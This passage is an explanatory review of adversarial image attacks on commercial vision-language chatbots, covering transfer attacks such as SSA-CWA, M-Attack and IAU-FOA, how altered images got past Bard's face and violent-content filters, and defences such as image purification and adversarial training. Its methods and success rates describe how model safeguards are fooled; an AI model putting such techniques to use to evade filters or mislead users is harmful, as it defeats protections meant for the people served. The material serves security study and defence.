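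Counting each type of answer separately would avoid the problem. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) proposes this for attacks that seek harmful answers, where many studies had counted any answer except a refusal as a success. It divides answers into refusals, harmful answers that follow the instruction, and all other answers. A test of image descriptions would need four categories: correct, vague, wrong and refused.

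The intervals in the table cover only random variation in which images the group sampled. They exclude differences in how people would judge a borderline answer and the chance that a chatbot would answer the same question differently on another try. The Decoder presumed that Bing Chat used GPT-4V to recognise images, so the two products may not be independent. If Bing Chat did use GPT-4V, the 19-point difference between the two products' success rates came from the surrounding software, the model version or the scoring.

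### One surrogate or three

Dong and colleagues repeated the image embedding attack on Bard with every combination of the three encoders to see whether the ensemble mattered. Attacks using one encoder succeeded on 0% to 5% of the images, those using two on 10% to 15%, and the attack using all three on 20%.

This test used only 20 images, so 5% is one image and 20% is four. The 95% interval runs from 1% to 24% for one out of 20, and from 8% to 42% for four. The finding that combining encoders helps is more believable than the size of the improvement, since every pair did better than every single encoder and all three together did better than every pair. It also makes sense because one encoder learned from labelled photographs and the others from pictures with text. The results don't show whether using more than three encoders would have helped further.

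### Bard's filters

Bard also had at least two filters, one that blocked pictures of people's faces and one that blocked violent, bloody or pornographic pictures. Dong and colleagues found that altered images sometimes got past both.

Dong et al. tested the face filter on 100 images from each of two collections and counted a success whenever Bard described the picture. On high-resolution portraits, the success rate was 4% with a perturbation budget of 16 and 7% with a budget of 32. On small, low-resolution pictures of celebrities, it was 8% and 38% with the same budgets. They infer that a larger budget and a lower resolution make evasion easier, although the two collections also differ in other ways. The filter for violent and sexual content failed on 36 of 100 altered images.

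The paper does not report how many of these pictures would have passed the filters unaltered. If a filter normally misses a few faces in every hundred, that would be enough to explain the 4%. It could hardly explain the 38%, because the same dataset gave only 8% at the lower perturbation budget.

### Hardening the model or cleaning the image

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial images paired with the correct answers. Dong and colleagues call it arguably the most effective defence, but consider it a poor fit for large models. It tends to make a model less accurate on ordinary images, and it often takes ten times as long as ordinary training, which is already very expensive for a large model. A model trained to resist one kind of change may also fail on another, for instance when the attacker limits the total size of all the changes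 instead of the largest single change.

They prefer to clean each image before the model receives it, since a developer can add this step to a finished model. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It adds a small amount of noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that can generate clean pictures from noise. Ideally, this also removes the attacker's changes. As *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains, too much noise erases the content of the picture and too little leaves the attack intact. The cleaning also takes many steps, and *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) describes the computation they require as a limit on practical use. This computation must be repeated for every image, whereas the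 heavy computation of adversarial training is done once.

Chen and colleagues' experiments on classifiers only partly support this preference. With four ordinary classifiers as surrogates and a budget of 16/255, SSA-CWA succeeded on 94.6% of images against a classifier behind DiffPure. Its success rate against eight adversarially trained classifiers ranged from 22.9% to 80.2%, and was below 50% for six of them. But the same attack succeeded on only 16.3% of images against NRP, another cleaning method, so DiffPure's weakness does not extend to all cleaning methods.

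When the surrogates included two adversarially trained models, the attack's success rate against the most resistant classifier rose from 22.9% to about 59%. DiffPure did much better against fainter changes. With the same surrogates, the attack succeeded against it on 97.5% of images at 16/255 but on 33.2% at 4/255, a budget that researchers often use to test defences. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure outperformed adversarial training, often by a large margin, against attacks designed to take the cleaning into account. Neither paper tested a defence on a commercial chatbot.

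### The companies' rules

None of the four companies appears to have replied publicly to the study. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists' attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots* and The Decoder's article both lack a company response. (The newspaper also ties the success rates to 200 images, the number the group released with its code, but the rates come from 100.)

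Google and Microsoft published general rules that year on which flaws in AI products they treat as security problems. Under the criteria that Google (2023) announced on 26 October, an adversarial image can earn a reward if an attacker can use it to "reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control". A wrong output that gives an attacker no feasible way to cause harm earns nothing, so a castle described as two men would not qualify. Evading the face filter might qualify, if Google regards the filter as a security control and a success rate of 4% to 38% as reliable.

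Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, published in August 2023 before the Bing Chat test, lists altered inputs as a type of vulnerability. To qualify, they must consistently produce wrong outputs and have a demonstrable effect on security. An attack does not count if only the attacker sees the answer. This excludes all of Dong et al.'s tests on Bing Chat, because the researchers uploaded the images themselves. An altered image that misled other users could count. A later version of the classification keeps the category and reserves its highest ratings for attacks that steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf.

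## Targeted attacks on commercial models in 2025 and 2026

The two attacks of 2023 rarely produce a chosen description on the commercial models that followed. Li and colleagues tested both in 2025 on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. They paired each of 100 photographs with a target image and had the victim model describe both the altered photograph and the target. A language model then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The comparison also included AnyAttack, a network trained to produce the pixel changes directly, and the group's own method, M-Attack. These are the success rates with a perturbation budget of 16/255:

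| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 2% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| SSA-CWA | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| AnyAttack | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| M-Attack | 95% | 78% | 29% |

SSA-CWA had fooled Bard on 22% of images, but any misidentification of the main object counted as a success. AttackVLM is at a disadvantage in the comparison because it used one surrogate model, while M-Attack used three. M-Attack's success rate drops by about 40% without its ensemble.

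Li and colleagues noticed that in the images that failed, the pixel changes were spread almost evenly over the picture, without recognisable shapes, and that the victim models often gave vague answers, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". They put the share of vague answers among failures at around 20%, but it ranged from 6% for AttackVLM on GPT-4o to 76% for AnyAttack on Gemini. For SSA-CWA on Gemini it was 75%, or about 72% of all images, so the attack still disturbed Gemini's descriptions much of the time, although it almost never steered them to the target.

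The group concluded that the failed changes carried too little detail about the target. The amount of change doesn't explain the results, because M-Attack changed each pixel value by about 8 on average on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 9 for AttackVLM and 15 for SSA-CWA.

### Matching parts of the picture

AttackVLM compares the whole altered image with the whole target image. M-Attack instead takes a random part of the altered image in each round, enlarges it to full size and moves its embedding towards the target's. Many different parts of the image must then each have an embedding close to the target's, so the attack can't depend on one pattern that works only when the encoder processes the entire image. Most of the random parts include the centre of the image, and traces of the target gather there.

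Matching whole images gave the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the commercial models. Zhao et al. had found a similar reversal in 2023 when they compared matching text with matching images. Cropping the altered image was essential, but cropping the target as well made little difference. Rotating or shifting the altered image also worked fairly well, but varying its colours did not. Li and colleagues take these results as support for their idea about local detail. The results fit equally well with the older explanation that random variation stops an attack from fitting the peculiarities of its surrogates, at least when the variation is spatial.

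M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4.5 and 94% against o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It succeeded on 81% against the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 and 35% against that of Claude 3.7. Extra reasoning thus gave little protection, probably because it relies on the same distorted output of the vision encoder. OpenAI's later o3 model, which can zoom in on an image while it reasons, flagged suspicious areas in some altered images but still described something close to the target.

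Many of these matches were loose by a second measure. Li and colleagues wrote several keywords for each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's description matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of images, at least half for 54%, and all of them for 13%. The rates also depend on the perturbation budget. When the group halved it to 8, the success rate by the 0.3 criterion was 82% on GPT-4o but 5% on Claude 3.5. With a budget of 4, the rates were 26% and 1%.

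### M-Attack-V2 and IAU-FOA

The same laboratory later reported a weakness in its own method, M-Attack, in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026; this Zhao had no part in the 2023 study). The team compared the gradients from successive rounds of the attack. Gradients from two crops that shared most of their pixels had a cosine similarity of almost zero, although such crops should call for similar changes to the image. This is probably because many vision encoders divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so a crop that starts a few pixels further to the left puts different content into every patch and changes the gradient.

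M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several crops before it changes the image. If the gradient from one crop varies around the common direction with variance $\sigma^2$, and the deviations of different crops have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, then the average over $K$ crops satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\Big)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

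With four crops and a correlation of 0.1, for example, the variance falls to at most about a third. Adding more crops reduces the first term further, but the bound never falls below the correlated part, $\bar\rho\sigma^2$. In the experiments, the cosine between successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2.

The group tested newer models than anyone else discussed here, again with a threshold of 0.3. On 100 image pairs, M-Attack-V2 raised the success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The averaging accounts for only part of the gain, since removing it lowered the rate on GPT-6 Astra by 11 points. The 2023 methods still performed poorly on these three models, with AttackVLM reaching at most 3% and SSA-CWA 11% to 17%.

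Results on 100 pairs are rough, so a difference of five or ten points between two attacks means little. On 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2's rates on the two GPT models were 53% and 52%. For a third GPT model, GPT-6 Luna, the paper reports 58%, 72% and 76% in three tests on 100 pairs that appear to use the same settings. Randomness in the victim models' answers may explain part of this spread.

People can also see some of the changes. Zhao and colleagues showed participants clean and altered pictures and asked them to identify the altered ones. With a budget of 16, participants recognised 42% of the M-Attack-V2 images and wrongly suspected 2% of the clean ones. With a budget of 8, they recognised 27% and wrongly suspected 7%. Unlike ordinary users, they knew that some pictures were altered.

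*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) presents IAU-FOA, an attack designed to make the changes work under different lighting. It varies the brightness and colour balance of the altered image while computing it, so that the result depends less on how one encoder responds to colour. Like the team's earlier FOA attack, it matches groups of patches between the two images, but it gives less weight to groups without a good counterpart.

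Removing the variation in brightness and colour from IAU-FOA lowered its average success rate on six commercial models from 85.5% to 67.5%, the largest loss from removing any component. Most of that gain doesn't depend on these particular variations, since replacing them with an older technique called Admix still gave 81.8%. The large loss seems at odds with Li and colleagues' finding that colour changes helped little, but the two attacks differ in other ways, and the M-Attack test used colour changes instead of cropping, whereas IAU-FOA adds them to an attack that already matches local patches.

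In August 2026 the group tested IAU-FOA on five newer models with 1,000 image pairs per model. An attack counted as successful if the similarity score was at least 0.5.

| Victim | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

The results on the five August models are the fairest in the paper because Jia and colleagues did not use those models to choose the attack's settings. They had chosen some of the settings by trying alternatives on six earlier commercial models, so the results on those six partly reflect that tuning.

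Claude was the hardest target in early 2025 and GPT-4o the easiest, but M-Attack now does much better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on the GPT-6 models. Jia and colleagues also found it more successful against Claude Opus 4.8 (53.5% of images) than against GPT-5.4 (21.9%). The tests can't show whether OpenAI hardened its models or just moved to an encoder that resembles the surrogates less. GPT-5.4 was also less robust than it appeared under M-Attack, because IAU-FOA reached 67.2% on it.

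Zhang and colleagues had found in open models that an encoder and a complete vision-language model rely on different parts of a picture. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) address this problem with an attack called VISTA. It hides parts of an image from an open vision-language model, tracks how the answers change, and concentrates the pixel changes on the parts that affect the answers most. They report success rates of up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying the victim model, and up to 97% with some queries. These are best cases, so they can't be compared with the averages of other attacks.

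### How similar is similar enough?

Every success rate in these studies depends on the score a match needs to count as a success. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. They ran their own PRAF-Attack and seven older attacks on 1,000 image pairs and counted successes at five thresholds. PRAF-Attack also uses the surrogates' intermediate layers and begins with a coarse version of the target image.

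| Threshold | M-Attack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, GPT-5.4 | PRAF-Attack, GPT-4o | PRAF-Attack, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.1% | 23.0% | 92.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.6 | 47.8% | 9.8% | 81.4% | 40.8% |
| 0.7 | 38.3% | 6.5% | 73.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.8 | 22.4% | 2.1% | 54.3% | 17.7% |
| 0.9 | 6.4% | 0.2% | 20.6% | 3.0% |

Under the judging model's instructions, a score from 0.3 to 0.5 means that the two descriptions share only a general theme. From 0.5 to 0.7, they have the same subject but differ in perspective or lack details. From 0.8 they are closely related, and at 1.0 they are nearly identical in meaning. If the target image showed a child eating cake, "a family at a restaurant" might pass a threshold of 0.3 but probably not one of 0.5.

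A threshold of 0.3 is lenient, but few images pass it by accident. AttackVLM hardly moves the newer models towards the target, and only 0% to 5% of its images pass. Most of M-Attack's successes at 0.3 must therefore come from the attack, even where the resemblance is loose. An attacker who wants a chatbot to mistake one product for another specific product would still have to meet a much stricter criterion.

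The thresholds help explain why Zhao and colleagues report a 98% success rate for M-Attack on GPT-5, while Wang and colleagues report 23.0% on GPT-5.4. Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 and 100 image pairs, while Wang and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.5 and 1,000 other pairs. On GPT-4o, M-Attack reached 95% in Li and colleagues' test and 68.1% in Wang and colleagues' test. Li and colleagues' conditions were similar to Zhao and colleagues', including the 0.3 threshold, so the change of threshold and images lowers the success rate on GPT-4o by about 27 points. Within Wang and colleagues' test, the rate is another 45 points lower on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o.

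The threshold alone can't explain the gap. M-Attack's average score on GPT-5.4 was 0.255. Based on the table, images that passed 0.5 contribute at least 0.134 to that average, leaving at most about 0.122 for the rest. Each image between 0.3 and 0.5 contributes at least 0.3, so at most 0.122/0.3, or about 41%, of images can be in that range. With a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack could therefore have reached at most about 64% on GPT-5.4, still 34 points below 98%. The remaining difference comes from the model, the images or how the model was prompted, and the model is the most likely cause. M-Attack also had low success rates with the lenient threshold on GPT-6 Astra (28%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (26%), tested on 1,000 pairs.

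Papers can disagree about an older attack by more than their thresholds explain. Li and colleagues measured a 42% success rate for AnyAttack on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3, while Wang and colleagues measured 0.9% at 0.5. AnyAttack's average score in the second study was 0.044, so its success rate there could be at most about 15% at 0.3. The two groups must have run the attack differently or used images on which it performs very differently. Papers also use different judges, which may give the same pair of descriptions different scores. Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o, while Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol for the newest models they attacked. The similarity between the 61% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6.1 Sol and the 61.4% for IAU-FOA on GPT-5.6-Sol is therefore a coincidence.

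### Cleaning images before the model sees them

In 2023 Dong and colleagues recommended cleaning images as a defence but did not test this defence on a chatbot. Jia and colleagues tried six cleaning methods on six commercial models, with 100 image pairs per model. Without a defence, IAU-FOA succeeded on 85.5% of images on average. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, lowered this to 80.3%. DISCO, a network trained to restore the clean value of each pixel from its surroundings, lowered it to 58.7%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, did almost as well, at 60.5%.

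The starting rate is higher than usual because these 100 pairs were easy. On 1,000 pairs, the same attack averaged 75.0% on the same six models, and the two older attacks in the defence test also scored about ten points lower than on the 100 pairs. The drop caused by each defence is therefore more informative than the rate that remains.

Strong cleaning can stop most attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested the diffusion-based method DiffPure at two strengths, using their success threshold of 0.3. On GPT-4o, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99% of images without a defence, 72% after light cleaning and 7% after strong cleaning. The older SSA-CWA succeeded on 6% after strong cleaning, so the newer attack had lost its advantage. But strong cleaning nearly redraws the image and may well remove details that users care about.

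None of these experiments shows how cleaning affects accuracy on unaltered images. A filter that blurs the attacker's changes can also blur small print, a number plate or a faint line on a medical scan, so a company would need to know how often it causes new mistakes on such images. The success rates also don't show whether cleaning restores the correct description. If the model's description of a cleaned image matches neither the original nor the attacker's target, the attack counts as a failure even though the user still gets a wrong answer.

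The attackers in these tests also did not account for the cleaning step when they computed their images. An attacker who knows or guesses the defence can include it in the computation, much as IAU-FOA includes changes in lighting, and look for pixel changes that survive it. This would probably reduce the measured protection. A company could vary the cleaning at random or keep it secret, but attackers can prepare for a range of methods.

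In adversarial fine-tuning, developers continue training an existing encoder on altered images until it responds to them much as it does to the originals. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), encoders hardened this way resisted adversarial images made on ordinary CLIP better than those made on other hardened encoders, so attackers could respond by using hardened encoders as surrogates. These results come from open models, and outsiders can't tell which commercial models, if any, use such encoders.

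### Wrong descriptions and broken rules

All of the targeted attacks above try to change how a model describes an image. When a chatbot describes a castle as a sports car, its language model is still following the user's request, but with false information about the picture. An image jailbreak instead tries to make the model comply with a harmful request. The success rates for M-Attack, M-Attack-V2, PRAF-Attack and IAU-FOA come from requests to describe an image, so they don't measure whether a model broke its rules.

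The evidence that jailbreaks transfer is much weaker. Two early studies failed to transfer them. Gupta and colleagues succeeded between models whose image embeddings closely matched, but an attacker can't check for such a match on a closed model. A high rate of targeted misdescription on a commercial model is therefore poor evidence that a jailbreak image would work on it too.

Misreading an image can still lead a model to break a rule when the rule depends on what the image shows. In 2023, altered photographs of faces got past Bard's filter, and Bard described pictures it should have rejected, although nothing had made it more likely to break rules in general. The same could happen to any service that uses a vision-language model to recognise forbidden images. An attacker may only need the model to describe an image wrongly, and even a vague description might be enough.
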